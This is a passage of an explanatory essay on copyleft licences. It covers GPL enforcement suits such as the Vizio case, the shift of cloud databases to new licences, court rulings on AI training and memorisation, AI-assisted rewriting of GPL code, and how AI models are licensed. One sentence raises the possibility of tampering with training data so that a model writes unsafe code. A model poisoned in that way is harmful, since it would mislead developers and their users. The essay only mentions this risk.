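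The suit began in a California state court in October 2021. Vizio moved it to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright claim, which the Conservancy would have no standing to bring. The federal judge sent it back in 2022, reasoning that a promise to hand over source code goes beyond anything copyright law requires. Vizio then made much the same argument in the state court, which denied its motion for summary judgment on 29 December 2023, according to the Conservancy.

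Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a law firm's note for its clients, describes the two remaining claims. The broader claim is that everyone who buys a device containing GPL code is an intended beneficiary of the licence and can enforce it. The narrower one is that Vizio made its own offer to provide the source code. The Conservancy says that a menu on the television offered the code to anyone who asked, and that a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support.

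On 4 December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled, without a trial, that Vizio had a duty to supply the code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). A tentative ruling only indicates which way a judge is leaning before the parties argue. In February 2026 Leal left both claims for a jury, because the parties disputed when the request took place, who made it and what the licence was meant to do.

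Some of the evidence against the Conservancy concerns the Free Software Foundation's intentions. An extract from the tentative ruling, posted by a reader at LWN, a news site for Linux developers, refers to an earlier finding that Vizio had evidence suggesting the Foundation "did not intend for third parties" to enforce the licence. This is consistent with the Foundation's published guidance, which gives the power of enforcement to copyright holders. The Conservancy can answer that the GPL's whole purpose is to give users the source, and that this right is worth little to them if they can't enforce it. Both readings seem plausible on the text alone, which is presumably why a jury has to hear the evidence.

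Vizio did win one point outright on 23 December 2025, when Leal ruled that GPLv2 does not oblige a maker to let owners reinstall modified software or to keep the device working if they do. *GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Torvalds, who had defended TiVo on the same ground, celebrated the next day. The Software Freedom Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed otherwise. It still wants the installation scripts that GPLv2 mentions, so the parties may still argue about how much of a working installation those scripts must provide.

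The trial was due to start in January 2026, but an older case overran and delayed it until 10 August. Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the Conservancy expected a ruling three to six months after the trial, or between November 2026 and February 2027. There was no public report of an outcome by early December. Even a clear victory for the Conservancy in this trial court would not bind other courts, but it would give buyers of similar devices an argument to copy.

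Sebastian Steck, a German software developer, sued the router maker AVM in Berlin in 2023 for the scripts he needed to rebuild and install LGPL libraries on a router he had bought. He got them without a ruling because AVM supplied them during the case. AVM had to pay his legal costs.

### The cost of enforcement

A customer who complained about Vizio in 2012, when the first complaints arose, has waited fourteen years. Few volunteers could sustain a case for that long. The Conservancy raised $250,007 in one summer appeal, partly to hire one litigation lawyer. *FOSS Community Invited to Historic Copyleft Trial* (2025) carries a notice that the appeal would also fund work on 3D printers, including alleged AGPLv3 violations by the manufacturer Bambu Lab. A company the size of Walmart can easily outspend such an organisation.

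Most enforcement therefore happens by letter. In 2015 the Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published enforcement principles that make compliance the aim, lawsuits a last resort and money secondary. Not everyone has followed them. Patrick McHardy, another developer of the Linux firewall, demanded payments from a large number of companies in Germany, often by getting them to sign undertakings and then claiming penalties for further violations. Many kernel developers saw this as profiting from honest mistakes. In 2017 a group of them promised to give violators of GPLv2 the same chances to correct their mistakes that GPLv3 provides.

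It is hard to know how often companies break the GPL unnoticed, because buyers cannot easily see what a binary contains. Even permissive licences, whose terms anyone can meet by copying a text file, are often not followed. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether AI datasets, models and applications labelled with permissive licences included the required licence text and copyright notice. About 74% of the applications on the code-sharing site GitHub had both, but only 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, did. The gap between the two sites suggests that habit and convenient tools do more for compliance than fear of a lawsuit, at least when complying is this easy, but this may not hold for a duty to publish valuable code.

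### Code that copyleft released

The best evidence that copyleft works comes from companies that wanted to keep their code closed but published it because of the licence. Two early examples involve GCC, the GNU Project's compiler. MCC, an industry consortium that normally kept its work proprietary, wrote GCC's C++ support and released it freely because, by Stallman's account, the GPL left no other way to release it. NeXT, the computer company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, added Objective-C support. It proposed to ship its part as a binary and let users link it to GCC themselves. The Free Software Foundation's lawyer said this would still break the licence, and NeXT published the source.

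Routers are the clearest case of copyleft benefiting ordinary users. In 2003 Linux developers found their code in the Linksys WRT54G, a popular home router, and after they complained the company released the source code. Hobbyists used it to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that now runs on many models from other manufacturers. Linksys's owner, Cisco, was slower to bring its other products into compliance. The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in December 2008, and in a settlement the following May, Cisco agreed to make a donation and appoint an officer at Linksys to oversee compliance.

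Linux is copyleft's largest success, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to the licence. Around two thousand developers contribute to each new version, most of them paid by companies that compete with one another. The software analyst David A. Wheeler argues that copyleft made this possible by assuring each contributor that rivals could not make the shared work proprietary. FreeBSD, a comparable system under a permissive licence, offers some support for his argument. Sony built the PlayStation 4's operating system from it and had no duty to publish its changes. But the comparison is imperfect, because FreeBSD's Unix ancestor was the subject of a lawsuit by AT&T's Unix subsidiary in the early 1990s, just as Linux was gaining users.

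Companies also share a lot of code that no licence requires them to share. When GCC moved to GPLv3, Apple stopped adopting new versions and put its effort into LLVM, a permissively licensed compiler. Apple, Google and others still publish most of their improvements to LLVM, because keeping a private version up to date with everyone else's changes takes a lot of work. So copyleft does not seem to be necessary for large-scale cooperation. It matters most for a company like Linksys, which had finished its product and had little other reason to share its code.

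### Microsoft, SCO and the antitrust challenge

Proprietary vendors initially saw copyleft as a threat. Internal Microsoft memos that leaked in 1998, known as the Halloween documents, described open source as a direct danger to the company's revenue. In May 2001 Craig Mundie, a senior Microsoft executive, attacked the GPL in a speech at New York University, arguing that a firm that mixed GPL code into its products could lose control of its own code. Weeks later Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, called Linux "a cancer that attaches itself in an intellectual property sense to everything it touches".

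Firms that carelessly mixed GPL code into their own had some reason to worry, but Ballmer was wrong to compare Linux to a cancer, because they could always remove the GPL code.

SCO, a company with a Unix business, sued IBM for billions of dollars in 2003, alleging that IBM had unlawfully put Unix code into Linux. SCO's chief executive also argued in public that the GPL conflicted with the American constitution, but no court accepted that. In 2010 a jury found that Novell, not SCO, owned the Unix copyrights. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-long Linux ownership dispute effectively dead after Xinuos appeal rejected* (2026) reports that SCO's successor settled with IBM for $14.25 million in 2021, and that a federal appeals court rejected a related suit on 10 August 2026 because the claim was too old. Xinuos, which had bought SCO's Unix business, brought that suit in 2021 and said it would ask for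 a rehearing.

Daniel Wallace, who wanted to sell an operating system, challenged the GPL under competition law. He claimed that IBM, Red Hat and Novell had used the licence to fix the price of Linux at zero, so that nobody could compete. In *Wallace v. IBM* (2006), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case, and Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that free software has "nothing to fear from the antitrust laws". Selling below cost harms consumers only if the seller can drive out rivals and then raise prices. The GPL prevents sellers from raising prices later because anyone may copy the program and give it away.

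Microsoft's position changed slowly, and copyleft played a small part. In 2009 the company gave the Linux kernel about 20,000 lines of code that helped Linux run on its servers. A developer had noticed that one of the drivers combined GPL code with closed parts, but Microsoft denied that this was why it published the code. By 2014 its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, was saying that Microsoft loved Linux, and in 2018 the company bought GitHub. Its president, Brad Smith, admitted in 2020 that Microsoft had been "on the wrong side of history". The company had also found a better way to make money from Linux, by renting out computers that run it. A company in that business can change the software on its own servers without publishing the changes.

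### Cloud services and relicensing

The same gap worried smaller companies that wrote databases and gave them away. They had expected to earn money from support and hosting, but Amazon and other large cloud providers began selling hosted versions of their databases. The Affero GPL did not really solve the problem, because a provider can run the database software unchanged and keep the valuable part, its own tools for managing thousands of customers' databases, in separate closed programs.

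MongoDB had used the AGPL from the start, but in October 2018 it moved new versions of its database to a licence it had written, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Anyone who offers the program as a service under the SSPL must publish the code for the whole service, including the software for backups, monitoring and hosting. No large provider was likely to do that, so in practice they had to pay MongoDB or not offer the new versions as a service. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known list of open source licences, does not accept the SSPL as open source.

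MongoDB could make this change because outside contributors had signed agreements giving it the rights it needed, so copyleft bound everyone except the company. No single owner holds such rights over Linux. This protects Linux from a similar change, but it also made it hard for Hellwig to prove which code was his.

Elastic and Redis could change their licences more easily, because their main programs were under permissive licences that allow anyone to put new versions under different terms. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, dropped the Apache licence in 2021 and offered a choice between the SSPL and a restrictive licence of its own. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, switched from the BSD licence to a similar pair of options in March 2024. Neither company could withdraw the versions it had already released, and others continued developing them. Amazon continued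 the last Apache version of Elasticsearch under the name OpenSearch, and within days of the Redis announcement Amazon, Google and others were backing a continuation of Redis called Valkey.

Both companies then added the AGPL as an option, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025, while MongoDB has stayed with the SSPL. The AGPL let Elastic and Redis call their programs open source again, and it still discourages some competitors because many large companies avoid AGPL code. The strictest of the GNU licences has, oddly, become attractive to companies partly because their rivals dislike it, while they can still sell the same code on closed terms.

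### The GPL's falling share

WhiteSource, a company now called Mend that checks software for licensing and security problems, published the most widely quoted figures on licence use. In its database of several million open source packages, the share with copyleft licences fell from 59% in 2012 to 22% in 2021. WhiteSource weighted all packages equally, so a ten-line JavaScript helper counted as much as the Linux kernel. This favours permissive licences, because JavaScript programmers publish enormous numbers of small packages and their standard tool suggests a permissive licence by default. In GitHub's own 2015 count of projects on its site with a recognisable licence, the permissive MIT licence was the most common at about 45%, while the two current versions of the GPL together had 22%.

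In 2012, by contrast, John Sullivan of the Free Software Foundation found licences from the GPL family in more than nine out of ten packages in Debian, a large collection of programs for Linux systems. Debian contains a lot of older and larger software, so this is weak evidence of what new projects choose. The decline among new projects is probably real, but the number of GPL programs can grow even as their share falls, and the licences on older programs still apply.

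Some projects have moved from permissive licences to copyleft after a bad experience. Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, left a permissive licence for the LGPL in 2002 because companies were selling closed versions of it. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which makes Linux work on Apple's recent computers, cited that history when it announced a move from the MIT licence to GPLv2 or later. It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* reports that people had been taking unfinished code from the developers' personal copies, and in some cases rewriting it with AI to hide where it came from. The GPL gives Asahi grounds to object to a closed copy if its developers can still recognise the code as theirs.

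## Does copyleft survive AI systems that learn from and rewrite code?

Asahi Linux's developers changed their licence partly because people were using AI to disguise copied code. The models that make this easy learned to program from public code, including GPL code. The author of a GPL program might object when a company trains a model on it, when the model outputs matching code for somebody else, or when somebody uses the model to rewrite the whole program so they can release it under another licence. So far courts have ruled mostly on training, and mostly in cases about books, songs and pictures.

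### Training on GPL code

If the law lets a company train a model on code without the author's permission, the company can ignore the GPL when training. Even if training does need permission, the GPL may well give it, because it allows private copying and modification without conditions. The author could then object only if the company distributed something that contained the program, which might be the model or the code it generates.

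In the United States, AI companies rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was taken and the effect on the original's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence for language models trained on books. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found the training "quintessentially transformative", meaning it put the books to a new purpose. But he would not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate sites, and the company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. According to The Rio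 Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), he added that copying for AI training will often be illegal. The authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and held that ROSS Intelligence's training was not fair use. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' competing Westlaw service. The court distinguished this tool, which only found existing passages, from AI that writes new text. It counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, whereas Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost fees of that kind. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) describes the two approaches as difficult to reconcile.

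Free software authors get only limited help from these cases. They put their code online for anyone to copy, so they can seldom claim the kind of piracy that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Most of them charge nothing and would struggle to show lost sales, though a company such as Artifex, which also sells commercial licences, could do so more easily. Chhabria's concern about flooded markets could help others, since a coding assistant can produce a substitute for a library it learned from. The Third Circuit also wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. A GPL author could argue that AI companies had plenty of permissively licensed code to train on instead.

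The best-known lawsuit about code has tested none of this. In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a paid assistant that writes code in response to prompts, and Codex, the OpenAI model behind it. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of their original claims, including one for fraud, in May 2023. The programmers never pressed an ordinary claim for copyright infringement. Their main argument relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing information such as the author's name and the licence terms from a work. They said Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" and left this information out. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* suggests they chose the DMCA for its damages, which can reach $25,000 for each violation.

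Tigar dismissed this claim too, because the programmers had not alleged that the output was identical to their code. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that nobody can remove information from a copy that never contained it. The programmers themselves had described Copilot as predicting likely code from statistical patterns instead of fetching stored files, so the judges treated its output as a new work. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped authors' notices from the code before training, but the judges would not consider this because the programmers had failed to correct Tigar's repeated statements that the case was not about training.

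In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling as a big win for programmers. Two claims for breach of contract are still before the lower court. As in the Vizio case, a contract claim might in principle force a defendant to comply with a licence. But it works only against someone who accepted the licence, and a company protected by fair use can argue that it never had to accept it.

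### Does a model contain the code it learned from?

If a model contains GPL code, anyone who offers the weights for download is distributing that code and has to meet the GPL's conditions. A company that keeps the same model on its own servers isn't distributing the weights, so it would have no obligations under the ordinary GPL until the model's output reached a customer. Copyleft could therefore burden open-weight developers more than closed ones, which is the opposite of what Stallman wanted.

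In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers within a week of each other. In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy of the photographs it had learned from. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), writing that the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

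Smith did not decide whether the training was lawful. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. Getty had also dropped its claim about the output, and said this was because Stability had agreed to block the prompts concerned. Smith allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is a copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

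In Munich, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Users who asked ChatGPT for these lyrics could get large parts of them almost unchanged. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the text it gave users were reproductions. The court found that the legal exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not the training itself. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that the company argues its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve. In July 2026 the same Munich judges ruled against the music generator Suno. DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* reports that they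 also found that the copying Suno had done for training in the United States was infringement.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they rested on different evidence. GEMA could show that a model output particular lyrics nearly word for word, whereas Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not reproduce Getty's photographs. A model may memorise a famous song, or a source file that thousands of projects have copied, yet keep nothing recognisable of most other works.

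If the Munich approach survives the appeal, GPL authors who can extract their own code from a model with simple prompts would have a case in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A GPL author could ask for a similar order against a developer, but it would not require the developer to publish the model under the GPL.

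### When generated code matches a GPL program

A developer who ships code from an AI assistant can infringe copyright without knowing it. If the assistant reproduces part of a GPL program but omits the licence, the developer isn't told about its conditions. Not every resemblance is infringement, because copyright protects the way a programmer has written something, not the method or function behind it, and short routines often have only a few sensible forms. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether Copilot's output infringes. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that a legal adviser to the EU's top court has suggested Google may be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers.

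*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often GPT-4 produces code that resembles copyleft programs. The researchers took 146 popular Java projects under the GPL and similar licences, all old enough to have been available for GPT-4's training. From these they selected 7,347 methods (named routines within a program) that were at least ten lines long and had a written description. They gave GPT-4 each method's description and opening line, asked it five times to write the rest, and compared the answers with the original using JPlag, a plagiarism detector. JPlag compares the sequence of basic elements in two programs, so renaming the variables does not hide a copy. It scores similarity from 0 to 1, and after inspecting a sample, the researchers treated scores above 0.7 as suspicious.

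GPT-4 rarely produced a close match when given only the description. About 83% of the methods scored zero, and 3.35% had at least one suspicious answer among the five. When the researchers also supplied the rest of the class, the larger block of code the method came from, the share with a suspicious answer rose to 19.5%, and the number of methods with at least one perfect score rose from 61 to 612. Colombo and colleagues warn that developers who accept some copyleft code may then receive more of it. They also told GPT-4 not to copy any known implementation, and found no sign that it could recognise when it was doing so.

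These figures measure resemblance, which is not enough to establish infringement. One of the perfect matches is a method that counts bribes in a queue, a common programming exercise that many people have solved in much the same way, so GPT-4 may not have learned it from a copyleft project. The researchers also supplied each class complete except for one method. The rest of the class reveals a lot about what that method must do, which would make independently written answers more alike too. Because only one method was missing, they did not test whether copying builds up from one accepted suggestion to the next.

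GPT-4 is long out of date, and there seems to be no comparable public measurement for current models, whose results could be higher or lower. The surrounding code made the most difference in this study, and coding agents now often read much of a project before they write.

### Rewriting a program to change its licence

Because copyright does not protect what a program does, anyone may write a new program that does the same thing. GNU itself began this way, as a compatible replacement for Unix. Companies that want to protect themselves against claims of copying use a clean room. One team studies the original and writes a specification of its behaviour, then programmers who have never seen the original code write a new program from the specification. If the original's owner sues, the company can show that these programmers had no opportunity to copy the code.

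Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the GPL had practical force only because complying used to be cheaper for companies than rewriting the code. The history of GCC fits this argument. NeXT published its Objective-C code when the alternative was to find or write another compiler. Apple later avoided GPLv3 by putting its effort into LLVM, but few companies could have afforded to do that.

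Hatta's main example of easy rewriting is chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. It was under the LGPL, and its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, could not simply relicense code that other people had written. In March 2026 Blanchard used an AI coding agent to produce what he called a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" in about five working days. He wanted chardet to be eligible for Python's standard library, and also cited a 48-fold gain in speed. A JPlag comparison found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the library's original author, who had been publicly silent for more than a decade, objected that Blanchard had had "ample exposure" to the old code and so could not claim a clean-room rewrite.

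No court had considered the dispute when Hatta wrote. Pilgrim seems right that this was not a clean room. Blanchard knew the old code, and the model may have learned from it too, since chardet had been public for years. Someone who had never read the library would therefore face the same difficulty. But a clean room is only a way of proving independence, and the law does not require one. Pilgrim would still have to show that the new version copies protected parts of the old one. The low overlap makes that hard, although courts can also find infringement in similar structure even where no lines match.

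AI rewriting creates a different problem for whoever wants to license the result. In January 2025 the United States Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make a person the author of what a model writes. Nobody can enforce the licence on a rewritten library if its code has no copyright owner. This matters little for the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, but a copyleft project that relies heavily on AI agents may own the copyright in too little of its code to enforce the GPL.

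Chardet's users still have free software. A company that rewrites a GPL library and keeps the result closed is a greater threat to copyleft, and outsiders may never notice it. Faster rewriting also weakens enforcement. A manufacturer caught shipping BusyBox without the source has always been able to replace the code, but if that takes only a week, the manufacturer has less reason to publish its improvements. It would remain liable only for the devices it had already sold.

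Hatta expects small libraries to lose their protection first and only the largest systems to keep it. Size may not protect those systems for long, as coding agents take on larger projects. A company that rewrote Linux would also have to support new hardware and fix security holes for years, which is probably a better reason to stay with the original. But AI could make maintenance much less work too, which would also weaken companies' main reason for sharing improvements to permissively licensed projects such as LLVM.

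### Coding assistants and software freedom

Stefano Maffulli, a former head of the Open Source Initiative, draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the chardet rewrite. In Hatta's account, Maffulli calls the GPL a "permission slip" because it gave everyone the right to change a program, but most people could not program and had to rely on those who could. On this view, someone with no training can now have an AI agent overhaul an abandoned library in an afternoon, so coding assistants give people the practical freedom to change software that the GPL only promised.

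The same reasoning applies to closed programs. If people can rebuild a program from its behaviour, its owner gains less by withholding the source code. Stallman could not add a jam warning to the Xerox printer because he had only a binary. Today he might ask an agent to work out how the printer communicates and write new software for it.

Rebuilding a closed program is still harder than rewriting a GPL one. A coding agent can rewrite GPL code from the source, often with a set of tests to check the result. Anyone replacing a closed program must infer how it works, and may have agreed to a licence that forbids reverse engineering. A manufacturer can also build a device that rejects outside software, as TiVo did, and an online service keeps its users' data on its own machines. Better programming tools do not remove these obstacles, so easier rewriting will probably help companies escape copyleft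 sooner than it helps most users escape proprietary software.

Hatta's main objection to Maffulli is that users of a hosted AI assistant have exchanged dependence on a program's maintainer for dependence on the company that runs the model. That company can withdraw the service, refuse certain changes or keep a record of the code. Maffulli concedes that it would be "a lot better" if the code generators were open source AI. Downloadable weights would remove much of this dependence, but Hatta points out that users still could not check whether someone had tampered with the training data to make the model write unsafe code.

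## Can an AI model be licensed as free software is?

The GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". For an ordinary program, that is the text its programmers wrote. A developer produces a model's weights by running training code on a large collection of data. Someone who wants to change the model might need the weights, the data, the code or all three, so it isn't obvious what a copyleft licence on a model would require anyone to share.

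### What counts as a model's source code

Most people who change a model start from its weights. The archive with the massacre testimony could fine-tune its model without seeing the original training text. Retraining from scratch would cost far more and would probably produce a different model.

The weights are less useful for finding out why a model goes wrong. If the archive's model keeps misreading one dialect, the staff may want to check whether the training data contained any of it. They would also need the data to build a version that had never learned from certain documents, because fine-tuning doesn't reliably erase earlier training. Even the code and the data together may not be enough to rebuild the same model. Hatta points out that the result also depends on the settings and random numbers used in training, the software libraries and the type of chip.

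In 2025, Debian's volunteer maintainers argued about what counts as a model's preferred form for modification, because they had to decide which models could go into the main part of their collection. Some people who worked in machine learning said it was the weights. Stoutner (2025), writing on the project's mailing list, called training data "one of the preferred forms of modification" and said models released without it should go into the separate section for non-free software. A proposal before Debian's developers would have excluded some models even if they met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

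The definition of a model's source affects who can lawfully distribute it. Suppose a developer releases weights under the GPL but keeps the training data secret. Anyone may pass the model on if the weights alone are the source. But if the source includes the data, only the developer can lawfully distribute the model, because recipients cannot supply data they never had.

### The Open Source AI Definition

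In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which adapts the four freedoms of free software to AI systems. It requires developers to provide a system in the preferred form for modifying it, which means the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list any data that others can download or buy.

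The developer therefore doesn't always have to hand over the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data, which is viewable online, and obtainable data, which may cost money. They need only describe data that they cannot share, such as patients' records. A hospital could use that description to assemble a similar dataset from its own records. The definition itself is less demanding. It calls for a listing of public data but doesn't expressly require developers to supply copies of open data.

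The legal argument for the compromise is reasonable. An article in All Things Open notes that European copyright exceptions let developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them. A rule requiring developers to release every training file would exclude models lawfully trained on such works. The Open Source Initiative argues that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while closed developers could keep using everything.

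Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the Initiative had given up too much, because the public could not reproduce a system without stricter rules on its training data. He blamed the Initiative's wish to publish a definition that some existing system could already meet, which favoured the companies that had built those systems. The original Open Source Definition, by contrast, had followed more than a decade of experience with free programs. He also complained that nobody had properly consulted the writers, artists and musicians whose work goes into the data. He wanted the definition reissued as recommendations, but admitted that he didn't know whether freely licensed training data was the only acceptable answer, and guessed that finding an answer would take at least ten years.

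The Free Software Foundation also holds that the training data and related scripts should respect the four freedoms (*Free Software Supporter*, 2024). It has not finished its criteria. Kooyman and Siewicz said in their slides for a 2025 talk, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. They conceded that the parts of a model that aren't software have no equivalent of source code, and left open whether it could be morally justifiable to use a model whose training data is unavailable.

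A hospital model trained on private records may be well worth using even if nobody calls it open source, which suggests a way round the Open Source Initiative's medical example. The Initiative is right that its older definition never required anyone to prove that a binary could be rebuilt exactly. But a programmer with the source code can usually build the program, whereas a hospital with only a description of the training data must first find thousands of comparable patients.

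Kühn's suspicion that the definition was made to fit existing products is only partly fair. The volunteers who tested models against it passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of them research models, but failed Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The Digital Public Goods Standard, which certifies open technology for development work, is stricter and adds further requirements. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system has yet been recognised under it.

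### Does anyone own the weights?

A copyleft licence works because copying a program without permission infringes copyright. If nobody holds copyright in a model's weights, anyone who obtains them can copy and change them without accepting a licence's conditions.

American copyright protects only works with a human author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, follow the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley in thinking that weights probably fail this test, though no court has settled the matter. Copyright does protect binaries, even though a compiler produces them automatically, because they are translations of source code that a person wrote. Weights aren't a translation of the training code, which might be a few thousand lines long and would produce quite different weights from different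 data. A developer does make many creative decisions, such as which data to include and how to reward the model's answers, but it would have to persuade a judge that those decisions appear in the weights as its own expression.

The Munich judgment on song lyrics does not help developers much here, because if a model contains copies of songs, the copyright in them belongs to the songwriters.

A developer who has no copyright in a model could still rely on contract, but only against people who agreed to it. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page, which is good evidence of agreement. Someone who downloads the same file from another user's page may have agreed to nothing. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless visitors had notice of them. Contract therefore lacks the GPL's most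 useful feature, a direct licence from the original author to everyone who receives a copy. In the earlier example, Ana could act against Carla because Carla needed Ana's permission to copy the program. If Ana had published weights that no one owns, and Carla got them from Ben without agreeing to anything, Ana would probably have no claim.

Uncertainty about whether a developer owns its model's weights hardly matters for a permissive release. If the developer owns them, an MIT licence lets people use them, and if it doesn't, people never needed its permission. The licence still reassures users that the developer won't sue, and it covers any accompanying code, which is easier to protect. The uncertainty matters much more to developers who want to forbid certain uses or make others share their improvements.

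The Open Source AI Definition lets a developer require that modified versions carry the same terms, but it doesn't specify what legal right would make that requirement binding.

### The licences developers use

Chae and colleagues examined the licences of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. About 85% had an explicit licence. Ordinary permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. No popular open-weight family relies on the GPL.

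DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 that August. Both licences meet the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's older test for software licences. The models don't meet the Initiative's newer definition of open source AI, because neither company published the required information about its data. DeepSeek has also used its own licence, which lists forbidden uses, so its terms vary between releases.

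Meta's licence for Llama looks permissive to most businesses, but any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This rule can exclude Meta's largest rivals, but it doesn't affect companies that pass the threshold later. Everyone else must follow Meta's acceptable use policy and include the agreement with any copy they distribute, modified or not. Since version 3.1, anyone who releases a model improved with Llama or its output must also start that model's name with "Llama". The user threshold and the use policy both prevent the licence from meeting the Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against groups of people and against fields of use.

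Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are meant to prevent harm without restricting competitors. They let people copy and adapt a model but forbid a list of uses, which may include surveillance and crime prediction. The best-known example is the licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers called BigScience released in 2022. Anyone who shares a modified BLOOM must impose the same restrictions on its recipients. Copyleft also requires licence terms to be passed on, but RAIL's terms prohibit certain uses and let a company keep its improved version closed. Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative thought BLOOM would probably meet the Open Source AI Definition if the model's licence terms changed.

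In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation called Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) nonfree and unethical. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it objected that RAIL restricts users without giving them the training data, settings and code they need to control a model. It recommended strong copyleft licences, with the copyright held by organisations that can afford to enforce them. This is sound advice for the training code, but it may not help with the weights if nobody can hold copyright in them.

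Some public bodies disagree with the Foundation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models with a licence that rules out unethical uses. The paper also says that more research is needed on whether RAIL licences work.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence. The added clause requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if they use the model or anything derived from it. Requiring on-screen credit does not by itself disqualify a licence, since the Open Source Initiative has approved one with such a requirement. It is less clear that a licence may impose the requirement only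 on large companies. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry records published weights but no training code, so the model would fail the newer definition anyway.

| Licence and example | Main conditions | Meets the Open Source Definition? | Binds versions made by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Keep the notice and licence text | Yes | Only the notice carries over |
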